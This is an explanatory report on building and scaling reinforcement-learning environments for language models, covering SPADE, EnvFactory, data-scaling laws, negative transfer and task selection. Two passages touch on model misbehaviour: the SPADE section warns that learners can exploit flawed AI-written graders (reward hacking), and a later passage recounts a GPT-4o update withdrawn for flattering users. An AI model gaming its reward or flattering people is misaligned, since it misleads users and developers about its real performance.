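Absolute Zero generates single questions. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to whole environments in which the model acts over many turns. One model is again both designer and learner. As the designer, it writes a hint and a Python program that sets the starting state, responds to each action and gives the reward. As the learner, it attempts the environment with and without the hint.

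The designer's reward depends partly on how much the hint helps the learner, so the hinted attempts replace PAIRED's second learner. In one environment about an audio signal, the average return was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a regret of 0.35. If the hint doesn't help, the environment is probably too easy or too hard. The designer earns another reward, with a somewhat larger weight, when the learner wins 40–60% of its attempts without the hint.

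Liu and colleagues found that a model designing environments from only its own ideas soon repeats itself. They therefore gave it passages from mathematics and science documents to build on, and a memory of earlier environments that had proved useful. Without the documents, the model once wrote the same maze task 41 times in a row. By one measure, 100 environments it designed without the documents had only as much variety as 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 when it had the documents.

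The table shows average scores on eight outside benchmarks for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model they trained:

| Training environments | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 50.2 |
| RLVE, a set of 400 that people built | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the memory or training for the designer | 40.5 |
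| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

SPADE beat a fixed set from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, so adapting to the learner seems to help a lot. But its advantage over RLVE was only 1.6 and 1.7 points for the two smaller models. About four fifths of the largest model's gain came from four sets of generated logic and reasoning puzzles, the tests most like the training games. That model's scores on competition mathematics rose by only about a point.

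Training with simulated business tools also helped, raising the largest model's score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, from 62.0 to 75.9. The baseline was the original model, so the gain doesn't show that these environments were better than ones people could have built.

The supply is smaller than it looks. Even late in training, the learner won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the planned environments. The main checks on the games establish only that the program runs. A game with a flaw that the learner exploits half the time would fall in the middle of the designer's target range. If AI systems write the graders as well as the tasks, laboratories still need some way to detect reward hacking.

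### Practice and imitation

Developers can use a generated environment for reinforcement learning or fine-tune a model on attempts recorded in it, often those of a stronger model. Reports of "training on synthetic environments" can mean either or both.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, measured the two stages separately. Their system builds simulated tools for work such as booking travel or managing an office. One AI agent searches the web for real services to copy, and another writes the database and the code. A third agent then checks whether:

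- the tools match their descriptions;
- they run without errors;
- they return the expected results;
- they change the database correctly.

It sends back an error report whenever a check fails. The result was 85 environments with 842 tools.

The system then writes requests that need several of these tools in a sensible order. It makes some of the requests vaguer, because real customers rarely spell out every step. Several agents attempt each request, and the system keeps the best attempt as the reference answer. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 1,622 conversations and then used 953 others for reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over four tool-use benchmarks:

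| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.1 | 27.3 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.2 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

Reinforcement learning added more than fine-tuning for the two larger models and less for the smallest. It worked less well without fine-tuning. On one multi-turn benchmark, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 33.5 to 41.4 with reinforcement learning alone, and to 48.5 with both stages. Qwen3-8B got worse on a customer-service benchmark when trained with reinforcement learning alone.

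*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (Jing, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used only imitation. Its method takes an existing environment and makes the same goal harder to reach. For example, the model might have to look up a link and prepare an export before opening a document it could once open directly. GPT-5.6 Sol proposes the changes. A checking program then rebuilds the new environment from the old one, follows the public instructions, and confirms that all the original facts are still accessible. Each accepted version becomes the starting point for the next, for up to ten rounds.

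The researchers collected attempts by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the harder environments and fine-tuned three smaller models on them. On three benchmarks, these models scored 7 to 15 percentage points higher than models that imitated the same number of attempts in ordinary environments. Part of the advantage may come from longer examples, because attempts in the harder environments take more steps. The experiment also relies on having a stronger model to copy, and a leading laboratory may not have one.

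The method could easily make tasks too hard for reinforcement learning. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 83% of the original tasks, 60% after at most one round of changes, and 5% after at most ten. If every task had the average pass rate, 78% of groups of eight rollouts on the original tasks would contain both a success and a failure. That share would rise to 98% after at most one round but fall to about a third after at most ten.

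Making old tasks harder eases one part of the shortage, since it can keep tasks useful for training after a model has mastered them. But the goals stay the same, so it doesn't identify new kinds of task that would build general ability.

### When synthetic data starts to hurt

In October 2026, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much synthetic data a training set can contain before results suffer. They looked separately at synthetic environments, tasks and trajectories (recorded attempts). For each, they estimated a discount $\kappa$, so that $D_r$ real items and $D_s$ synthetic ones are worth as much as

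$$D_r + \kappa D_s$$

real items. They also looked for the ratio of synthetic to real data at which performance collapses. By collapse they mean that the success rate, after peaking, falls 5% below what the model achieves with real data alone.

| Synthetic data | Value of one synthetic item at a 1:1 ratio | Synthetic items per real item at collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.71 real items | 9.4 |
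| Tasks | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| Trajectories | 0.34 | 1.4 |

So 100 real environments plus 100 synthetic ones were as useful as about 171 real ones. Each row gives figures for one method of generating environments, and another method collapsed at 6.2.

He and colleagues attribute the order to how firmly something outside the model constrains each kind of data. When an environment is a program, the computer tests it at every step, and a badly broken one stops working. Synthetic tasks are less constrained because, although someone can check whether the model achieved the goal, the goals themselves can drift until they are no longer useful. Trajectories sampled from the model reflect its habits, so training on them can reinforce its mistakes.

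This explanation is plausible, and it fits SPADE, whose designer made repetitive mazes when it had no outside documents to draw on. But He and colleagues didn't test it directly, for example by weakening the checks on environments and seeing whether they collapsed sooner. Running without errors is also a weak test of an environment, since a simulated shop can pass it and still charge the wrong customer.

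The ratios are consistent with the results of SPADE and EnvFactory, which trained entirely in synthetic environments and still produced better models, because the baselines differ. He and colleagues say a mixture collapses when it does worse than real data, but such a mixture could still be much better than no training. They also kept the total amount of data fixed when they estimated the discounts. If they did the same in the collapse tests, a high ratio meant that little real data remained, and the results wouldn't show that *adding* synthetic environments to an existing collection is harmful.

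Synthetic environments are much cheaper. He and colleagues put the cost of the method in the table at about $4 per environment, so a laboratory could generate almost 5,000 for the $20,000 that Kourabi and Patel report for a typical copy of a website. The two products are very different, but even if most of the synthetic environments were useless, the rest would still be cheap. The main expense would be finding out which ones to keep.

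### Gradual help or a sudden threshold

In a Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt argued that there is no particular reason to expect AI progress to jump once models can build good environments without help, though some people do expect this. Models can help people build mediocre environments long before they can do the whole job, so he expected the benefits to arrive gradually. He accepted that models making their own training material could eventually speed up progress, but in 2025 he saw little evidence that this had begun.

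A new class of good environments might take engineers a few days to build, so he thought a model would need to be at least 80% reliable on tasks that take a person 24 hours. He guessed that models would reach that level in about three years, or 2028. METR's later figures show time horizons doubling about twice as fast as the long-term trend, which would bring the date forward to roughly the first half of 2027.

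Laboratories already use models for much of this work. The clearest public case from 2026 is Xiaomi's CodeMidas project, where AI agents produced all the coding tasks. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that it had trained V3.2 partly in more than 1,800 environments built by an AI agent, and researchers at Huawei helped develop EnvFactory. The leading American laboratories have published much less about their methods.

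These examples fit Greenblatt's view that change will be gradual, because people still chose the source material, designed the checks and decided what the tasks should teach. In October 2026, investors were also still funding companies that build environments, so they evidently don't expect laboratories to stop buying them soon.

### Learning from real use

The alternative is to let models learn from the real world. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measured outcomes instead of a person's judgement before the outcome is known. A fitness assistant's reward, for instance, might depend on the user's heart rate and sleep. They also count practice with a proof checker as experience, so their idea includes some built environments.

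Products with many users can supply this kind of experience quickly. In September 2025, the coding company Cursor described how it trains the model that suggests edits as a programmer types, a service that handled over 400 million requests a day. In its example, a suggestion that the programmer accepts earns 0.75, one that the programmer rejects costs 0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

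$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should speak up only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor said the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and that programmers accepted them 28% more often.

Accepting an edit takes a second, so this is an unusually easy case. The success of a business plan might not be clear for a year, and by then many other things would have affected it. Real use also doesn't suit GRPO, which compares several attempts from the same starting state. A customer makes a request once, and the model can't cancel the same order eight times to compare methods, so developers need some other estimate of how well the model should have done.

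User approval can be a misleading reward too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed by weakening the signal that had limited flattery. In an environment built for training, a mistake like this would have affected only simulated users.

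### Physical experiments

The results of physical experiments don't depend on anyone's approval. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, the venture capitalist Zhan argues that people who build environments supply opinions instead of measurements, and that models can always exploit what they build. He thinks the lasting value lies with companies such as Periodic Labs, which tests its AI's proposals for new materials with experiments, and Skild, whose robots learn from real-world feedback.

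This goes too far, because many built environments don't rely on opinion. A Python interpreter computes a program's output as objectively as a laboratory instrument measures temperature. Measurements also need interpretation. Researchers at A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, originally reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials, partly because its automated analysis of X-ray patterns was unreliable. A model trained on that analysis could have learned to produce misleading patterns.

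Speed is the bigger obstacle. A-Lab attempted about 3.4 targets a day. At that rate, the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero would take more than 4,000 years. A laboratory could run many experiments in parallel and learn more from each, but most of the training would still have to rely on simulation or existing knowledge.

| | Built environment | Product use | Physical experiment |
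|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thousands of attempts at once | Fast for small actions, slow for long projects | Often hours or days per attempt |
| Cost | Mostly building, checking and computing | Cheap to collect, but customers bear the mistakes | Equipment and materials for every attempt |
| Safety | Harm stays inside if the isolation works | Mistakes affect real people | Mistakes can damage equipment or injure people |
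| Clarity of reward | Clear, but only as good as the grader | Often measures approval instead of success | Measured directly, but instruments and analysis can be wrong |

Real-world use is probably most valuable for showing developers which tasks to build, at least for work that people already ask AI to do. If an assistant often fails at correcting invoices, for example, a laboratory could recreate that job with invented customers and let the model attempt it thousands of times. A person or a model would still have to write a grader that recognises a correct invoice.

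## Whether more varied environments make models more capable elsewhere

If training a model to correct invoices improved it only at that task, developers would need an environment for every job, and no laboratory can copy every program its customers use. Developers would need far fewer environments if training in many different ones also helped models in unfamiliar ones. Researchers tested this in video games before they tested it with language models.

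### New levels and new games

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by a program. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on unseen ones. Agents with fewer than about 4,000 training levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a smaller gap remained at 16,000. A follow-up called Procgen (2019) repeated the experiment in 16 games. In some, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to play new levels about as well as familiar ones.

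Both projects show how many levels it takes to stop an agent from memorising them. They trained a separate agent for each game, so they don't show whether playing one game helps with another. A new CoinRun level has the same controls, physics and goal as the old ones, so the closest equivalent for a language model is a new task in an existing environment.

For XLand (2021), DeepMind used a program to generate varied games, each with its own three-dimensional terrain, objects and goals, such as holding one object or staying near another. The final agents trained on 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. They could then play several hand-designed games that they hadn't trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. For AdA (2023), an agent that learns a new task over a few attempts, DeepMind compared pools of 200 million and 25 billion training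 tasks, and the larger pool gave better results on unseen tasks. Variety also mattered, since larger networks gained less when the training terrain was simple.

Even XLand's agents kept the same body and controls in every game, so the games differed less than a spreadsheet differs from a code editor. The agents also had no pretraining, and pretraining might let a language model manage with less variety or benefit more from the same variety.

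### Environments, tasks and rollouts varied one at a time

The most detailed test with language models comes from He and colleagues. Developers usually add environments, tasks and rollouts together, so it is hard to know which of them helped. To separate their effects, the researchers wrote tasks that could each run in several environments. A mathematics problem, for instance, can run with a Python tool that clears its variables after each command or with one that keeps them. In mathematics and coding, the average task could run in 41 environments.

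They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in three series of runs:

- 8 to 256 environments, always with the same 10,240 tasks;
- 320 to 10,240 tasks, always with 256 environments;
- 1 to 32 rollouts for each pairing of a task with an environment.

Every run in the first two series used 256,000 pairings, with eight rollouts each. Adding environments therefore kept the total amount of training the same but reduced the number of pairings per environment from 32,000 to 1,000.

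If the model solves a share $p$ of the test tasks, the researchers define its loss as $L = -\ln p$. They then fit

$$L = L_\infty + A\,D_E^{-\alpha_E} + B\,D_T^{-\alpha_T} + C\,D_\tau^{-\alpha_\tau}$$

plus a small correction for how environments and tasks interact. $D_E$ is the number of environments, $D_T$ the number of tasks and $D_\tau$ the number of rollouts per pairing. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however much data the model had. A larger exponent $\alpha$ means that the corresponding term shrinks faster.

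| Quantity | Exponent | Effect of doubling it on its own term | Increase needed to halve that term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | −25% | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | −16% | 14 times |
| Rollouts | 0.11 | −7% | 545 times |

In the formula, doubling the number of environments removes a quarter of the loss due to having too few environments, not a quarter of the model's failures.

The order was the same in all 21 settings the researchers tested. These included models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, two other model families, PPO as well as GRPO, and tasks involving software repositories, websites, apps and search engines. The exponents varied, so the researchers make claims only about the order.

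### New worlds and new structures

What the 0.41 means depends on how one counts environments. He and colleagues count two environments as different if they differ in their tools, the form of their stored data, the effects of actions, or the way the grader works. They also distinguish three kinds of change, which are easiest to see in software repair:

| Change | Example | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
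| Content | A new bug in the same repository | 0.07 |
| Structure | The same repository with a different editing tool or test program | 0.28 |
| World | A different repository | 0.44 |

The researchers measured the exponent for content in mathematics and coding, where they varied only random seeds. They measured the other two exponents on software, apps and websites together. Other developers would often call a change of structure a change of harness. For example, the model might edit a range of lines in one version and have to rewrite the whole file in another.

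All of the mathematics and coding environments share one world, a server that runs Python, so the exponent of 0.41 measures the benefit of new structures but not of new worlds. Outside mathematics and coding, new structures helped about as much as new tasks, whose exponents ranged from 0.24 to 0.27. New worlds accounted for most of the advantage that environments had over tasks.

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on any formula. The researchers kept the number of environments at 64 and the amount of training constant, but varied how the 64 were divided between worlds and structures. They then tested the models on repositories and apps not used in training.

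| Training environments | Software repairs solved | App tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 world × 64 structures | 18.0% | 28.1% |
| 2 worlds × 32 structures | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| 4 worlds × 16 structures | 25.2% | 35.6% |
| 8 worlds × 8 structures | 26.1% | 36.5% |

Every row has 64 environments, but the bottom row is about eight points better than the top one, so a developer who reports only the number of environments leaves out most of what affects the result.

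The last doubling of worlds added just 0.9 points in each column. That might mean new repositories soon stop helping, but each doubling also halves the structures per world, which could hide some of the benefit. The researchers had only 11 repositories and 9 apps, so their results can't show whether a laboratory with thousands of repositories should look for more.

### Why more tasks can't replace more environments

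When there were few environments, adding tasks barely improved the model. Suppose a lab writes 10,000 tasks for one simulated online shop. The goals differ, but the buttons, error messages and order forms are always the same. The model soon learns how this shop works, and further tasks give it little practice at figuring out an unfamiliar one.

The fitted correction for this effect is $-0.18\,(D_E D_T)^{-0.21}$. It offsets part of the benefit of extra tasks, and more of it when there are few environments. The effect is modest with 64 environments or more. When He and colleagues quartered the quantities they were holding fixed, including the number of environments, from 256 to 64, the exponent for tasks fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

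At Meta, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a single environment. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, they trained Qwen3-8B on either 25,000 or 81,000 programming-contest problems. Progress levelled off early in both cases, and the larger set helped little more than the smaller one. For the same amount of training, adding 20,000 problems of a somewhat different kind to the smaller set worked better on most coding tests than using all 81,000 contest problems.

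The pattern also makes some results on the number of tasks harder to interpret. Xiaomi's CodeMidas scores, for example, rose with the number of tasks, but the number of codebases rose too. The smallest set had 1,000 tasks and so at most 1,000 codebases, while the full set drew on 3,185. The experiment can't show whether the extra tasks or the extra codebases helped.

He and colleagues used their formula to divide a training budget. For a Qwen3-14B run larger than any used to fit the formula, it gave 500 environments, 9,800 tasks and 30 rollouts per pairing. The trained model solved 51.3% of the test tasks, and the formula had predicted 51.7%. The model solved 47.3% when the data budget was divided equally among environments, tasks and rollouts, and 42.9% when nearly all of it went to rollouts. At small budgets, the three methods scored within about a point of one another.

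Cost changes the recommendation, because a generated task cost only $0.18 and a generated environment about $4. Where new structures and new tasks have similar exponents, tasks are the better purchase. New worlds were the best purchase of all if each cost less than about $40 in total. The researchers think a repository with a working harness and grader probably costs more than that, and a $20,000 copy of a website costs 500 times as much. So the kind of variety that seems to help most is also the most expensive. The $40 threshold comes from small academic runs, however, and a laboratory that spends far more on computing could justify a much higher price.

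### How far to trust the exponents

He and colleagues published two sets of figures that don't match. In a preliminary experiment with the same model and the same kind of tasks as the main one, going from 64 to 256 environments raised success from 28.1% to 31.2%, a slope of about 0.06. For the same range, they later reported slopes of 0.37 to 0.38, calculated directly from the loss, which imply a rise from 28.1% to about 47%. The two sets of figures can't both be right unless the preliminary runs differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

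Even the order is hard to see in the preliminary results:

| Fourfold increase | Success before | Success after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 256 environments | 28.1% | 31.2% | 3.1 points |
| About 2,600 to 10,200 tasks | 27.9% | 30.9% | 3.0 points |
| 2 to 8 rollouts per pairing | 25.4% | 30.6% | 5.2 points |

These comparisons start from different places on each curve, so they don't refute the order. A model with only two rollouts per pairing is clearly short of rollouts. Still, a developer who already had 256 environments would have gained only 0.3 points by doubling that number. The experiment with 64 environments is more convincing than the exponents because it compares success rates directly and the gains appear at every step.

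### When more environments made a model worse

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found that adding environments can do harm. They collected 200 image-based environments, mostly games and puzzles such as Othello, mini sudoku and sliding blocks. They held back 30 for testing and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads text and images, on increasing numbers of the others.

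The researchers first gave every run the same 7,680 training samples, with 16 rollouts for each sample. Performance went up and down as they added environments, which isn't surprising, since a run with 160 environments had only 48 samples per environment. They therefore repeated the experiment with 256 samples per environment, so the total grew with the number of environments.

Success in the 30 unfamiliar environments still fell, from a peak of 36.4% with 60 training environments to 23.6% with 160. The run with 160 had used about 41,000 samples, compared with about 15,000 for the run with 60.

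The researchers also tested every model on new puzzles from the 20 environments used in all of the training runs. The success rate on these puzzles peaked at 66.3% with 40 training environments and fell to 42.1% with 160. Both runs included the same amount of training on these 20, so the extra environments must have interfered with what the model had learned from them.

Each larger set contained all the smaller ones, so a few harmful environments added after the 60th, rather than the number of environments, could have caused the fall. Adding the environments in several random orders would help separate the two explanations.

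### Conflicting gradients

Training on one thing can make a model worse at another, which researchers call *negative transfer*. One possible cause is that two environments push the weights in opposite directions. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients from environments $i$ and $j$, their agreement is

$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}$$

This is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposites.

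If the two gradients are equally long and the training software averages them, a small step improves performance on each environment by $(1 + \cos)/2$ times as much as a step on that environment alone would. This fraction is one half for unrelated environments, where the cosine is 0, and one quarter at a cosine of −0.5. At −1, the two updates cancel out.

To test whether images made such conflicts worse, Zhu and colleagues built six environments, each with an image version and a text version that gave the same information. They trained separate models on each environment, then one model on all six.

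| Version | Average of six separate models | One model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4% | 69.5% |
| Images | 48.4% | 43.2% |

Mixing the environments lowered the average score by less than a point with text and by about five points with images. The gradients also conflicted more in the image version. However, mini sudoku alone, which fell from 72.9% to 59.1%, accounts for almost half of the drop with images. If the mixed model was trained on the same total number of samples as each separate model, as in most of the paper's experiments, it also saw only a sixth as many samples from each environment, so some drop would be likely even without any conflict.

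Models trained on a single puzzle often improved at others too. A model trained only to read rotated grids of numbers in images improved from 18.8% to 45.8% at reading grids in a spiral, slightly more than a model trained on the spiral task. Training on any one of the six image environments alone never reduced performance in another by more than three points. The damage seems to come mainly from training one small model on everything at once.

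### Choosing environments that work together

If some environments conflict, a developer might do better by training on a few carefully chosen ones. Zhu and colleagues collected 40 attempts at each environment, half by the small model and half by a stronger one, to describe what the environment requires. GPT-5 divided the attempts into reusable abilities, such as finding a target's position, and the researchers ended up with 72 core abilities across the collection.

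Their method then builds a set $S$ one environment at a time. At each step, it adds the environment $e$ with the highest value of

$$\text{new abilities covered} - \text{similarity to } S - \text{conflict with } S$$

The similarity term compares $e$ with the most similar environment already in the set. The conflict term uses the most negative gradient cosine between $e$ and any member of the set, or zero if none is negative. The method covered all 72 abilities with 30 environments.

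The table gives scores for models of 4 and 8 billion parameters in the 30 environments that no model had trained on. All the trained models had the same total number of samples.

| Training environments | 4B, single answer | 4B, many turns | 8B, single answer | 8B, many turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 spread over human-made categories | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
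| 30 chosen by the method | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

Choosing environments from across human-defined categories worked no better than using all of them. Without the conflict term, the 4B model's scores fell to 18.5 and 6.8. Although the selected set was based on the 4B model's gradients, it also worked better than the category-based set for a model from another family.

Part of the advantage came from more practice per environment. When the full collection also had 256 samples per environment, the 4B model trained on it scored 20.5 and 9.8. That almost closes the gap on single-answer puzzles, but it took more than five times as much training.

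Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Training on the 30 selected environments gave an average of about 18% on the held-out set, but the earlier run with 60 unselected environments reached 36.4% on what the paper describes as the same set. If both figures are correct, using twice as many environments and twice as much training, without selection, produced about twice the score. The drop in score from 60 to 160 environments is more informative than the absolute scores.

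### How far the benefit reaches

Whether training generalises depends on how much the test differs from the training tasks. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared small and large differences using the same models. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only the easier half of the tasks raised its success rate on the harder half from 17.4% to 77.5%, so the training generalised well to new tasks in a familiar environment.

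They then trained the model in one of five text environments at a time and tested it in the other four. The gains are in percentage points.

| Trained in | Gain there | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items from *Minecraft*) | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 65.4 | 3.1 |
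| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3 points elsewhere. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were about 51 and 3 points. Most of what the models learned seems to have been specific to the training environment, such as its commands and the routines that work there.

Some pairs of environments also showed large effects that are lost in the averages. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, while training in BabyAI cut it to 10.3%. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step, so the model may have come to rely on such a list. But BabyAI training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3% to 28.4%, which counts against any simple explanation. Xi and colleagues report that training on a mixture of environments gave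 the best balance, and that models forgot little when they trained in one environment after another.

Dividing a fixed number of tasks between several environments can improve a model's performance on tests less similar to its training tasks. Sancaktar and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B model on 20,000 problems in which it had to write a program that matched some examples. They trained another on 5,000 problems of that kind and 5,000 of each of three other kinds, in which it had to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or find an input that makes a program fail a test.

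The model trained on four kinds of problem did better at mathematics than the model trained on one, though neither had trained on mathematics. In coding, it was slightly worse on the first try but solved more problems within ten tries. It also didn't get worse at medium problems while improving on easy ones, as the single-environment model did. The models differed in which kinds of problem they trained on, as well as how many kinds. Predicting what a program will do might be better practice for mathematics than writing programs, and four kinds chosen differently might not have helped.

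### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict partly because researchers count different things. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, complain that "environment scaling" can mean collecting more attempts, writing more tasks or building worlds with new rules. They argue that only the last prepares an agent for unfamiliar worlds. On their definition, two environments differ only if an agent could tell them apart by acting in them. For a set $\Pi$ of ways to act, the distance between environments $E$ and $E'$ is

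$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z \mid \pi, E),\ P(z \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

where $z$ is the record of observations, actions and feedback, and $D$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the distance is zero, rewriting the underlying code has added nothing for the agent to learn. The paper is an argument for building more varied worlds and doesn't test how much they help. A large distance doesn't guarantee a useful environment either, since a game with arbitrary rules could be very distant from everything else.

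By this definition, both large collections are varied, but in different ways. He and colleagues mostly gave the model the same sort of mathematics and coding problems with different tools, so it could reuse nearly everything it knew and only had to stop relying on habits specific to one tool. The tasks in the other collection, such as Othello, poker and counting the spanning trees of a graph, have much less in common, so a small model has more to learn and there are more chances for one skill to interfere with another. That would explain why the first collection kept helping up to 256 environments while the second began to do harm after 60.

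Images probably explain another part of the disagreement. The experiments by He and colleagues used text, and the text version of the six-puzzle experiment also showed little interference. Zhu and colleagues found that their model failed mainly because it misread the picture or misunderstood the rules. When they gave it text descriptions and gradually withdrew them, the 4B model's score on unfamiliar many-turn environments rose from 12.2 to 16.8 with the same 30 training environments. Some of the apparent problem with variety may therefore come from difficulty reading images, which makes rewards rare and updates noisy.

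Model size may also matter, but the evidence is weak. The exponent for environments rose from 0.38 for the 4B model to 0.41 at 8B and 0.43 at 14B, with overlapping margins of error. Training on all 170 picture environments lowered the 4B model's score on unfamiliar many-turn environments and slightly raised the 8B model's. Both results fit the idea that a larger network can learn more skills before they interfere with each other.

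The number of environments is an especially poor guide to how much a model will improve when the collections come from different builders. Qwen3-8B scored 29.2 before training and 33.4 after training in *EnvFactory*'s 85 environments. It scored 32.7 after training in another collection of 191 environments, and 28.7, slightly below its untrained score, after training in one of 526. The training methods and tasks also differed, so these results don't show that fewer environments are better.

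Xu and colleagues also trained models on 50, 75 and 85 of their environments. Scores on a multi-turn test rose with each increase, and they interpreted the smaller second gain as a sign of diminishing returns. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10. Even if every doubling of the number of environments brought the same benefit, the first increase would have produced more than three times the gain of the second.

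### What is known about larger models

All of these experiments with language models used small open ones, and those testing the number of environments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Leading laboratories train much larger models on far more varied material. A model that already handles hundreds of kinds of software may gain little from another simulated shop. But it may also suffer less interference, or learn general skills that a small model can't. The small experiments can't show which of these effects is strongest.

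In its technical report on V3.2, a much larger model, DeepSeek describes reinforcement learning on general tool-use tasks in the synthetic environments that its AI agent had built. This training improved the model on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools it had not encountered during reinforcement learning. An earlier version, for which DeepSeek had limited reinforcement learning to coding and search, did not improve on the same benchmarks.

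This suggests that even a very large model doesn't get everything it needs from practice at code and search, and that synthetic environments can supply some of what is missing. It doesn't show how many environments were necessary. DeepSeek compared different kinds of training but didn't test different numbers of environments with everything else fixed, so 200 of its roughly 1,800 might have worked as well.

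No laboratory seems to have published that experiment for a model of this size, but the material for it probably exists. OpenAI has reportedly bought hundreds of copies of websites, enough to extend the comparison between worlds and structures far beyond eight worlds.

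## Whether it matters which tasks are picked from a pool

A laboratory that has thousands of tasks can try to get more out of them by training only on the most useful ones. Selection changes which tasks the model practises, or how often, whereas creating a task adds a goal or an environment that the pool lacked. People often discuss both as "data quality", but new tasks could be valuable even if selection turned out to be nearly worthless.

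Most selection methods favour tasks of middling difficulty. If a share $p$ of a group's rollouts succeed, the average size of GRPO's advantages, ignoring their signs, is

$$2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This value is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.6 at 10% and 0.28 at 2%, and it falls to zero when every rollout gets the same reward. A task that the model solves half the time therefore changes the weights most. But the value is still 0.87 at 25% or 75%, so aiming for exactly 50% gains little under this formula.

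### Difficulty targets in practice

People whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3% and a range of difficulties. One suggested a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. One researcher also wanted the tasks to share skills, which makes those at 0% more likely to become learnable later.

A developer might discard a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time, and move on to harder ones. The limited room for improvement, at most 30 percentage points, is a likelier reason than a lack of learning signal, since 94% of groups of eight attempts would still contain both a success and a failure. The 70% cutoff is a working habit, and Barber and Denain mention no experiments behind it.

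### Studies in which selection helped

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, on 8,523 problems from the MATH dataset. They recorded the average reward $r_i^k$ on each problem $i$ in each pass $k$ through the data, and compared it with the average over all problems, $\bar r^k$:

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_i^k - \bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - \bar r^k)^2}$$

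A problem scores 1 if the model's results on it improve exactly in step with the average, and 0 if the model solves it every time. Li and colleagues kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6 and trained the original model again on those alone. It averaged 58.1% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.0% when trained on the full set, 49.4% when trained on 1,389 random problems and 40.5% before training.

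Training on the selected problems has too small an advantage over training on the full set to mean much, since two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions. The advantage over random selection is much larger. But the scores used to select the problems come from a complete training run on all 8,523, so the method saves nothing unless later runs can reuse the selection.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided that preliminary run in *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. Their method, DEPO, picks problems that differ from one another, represent the pool well and are near the average difficulty. During training, it also skips problems on which the model's recent attempts show little exploration. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and coding.

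| Training problems | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 48.3 | 21.7 |
| All | 61.7 | 58.2 | 37.3 |
| Random fifth | 56.3 | 52.2 | 29.4 |
| Fifth chosen by LIMR's method | 58.2 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Fifth chosen by DEPO | 61.4 | 57.9 | 36.7 |
| The same fifth, with skipping | 61.1 | 57.3 | 36.6 |

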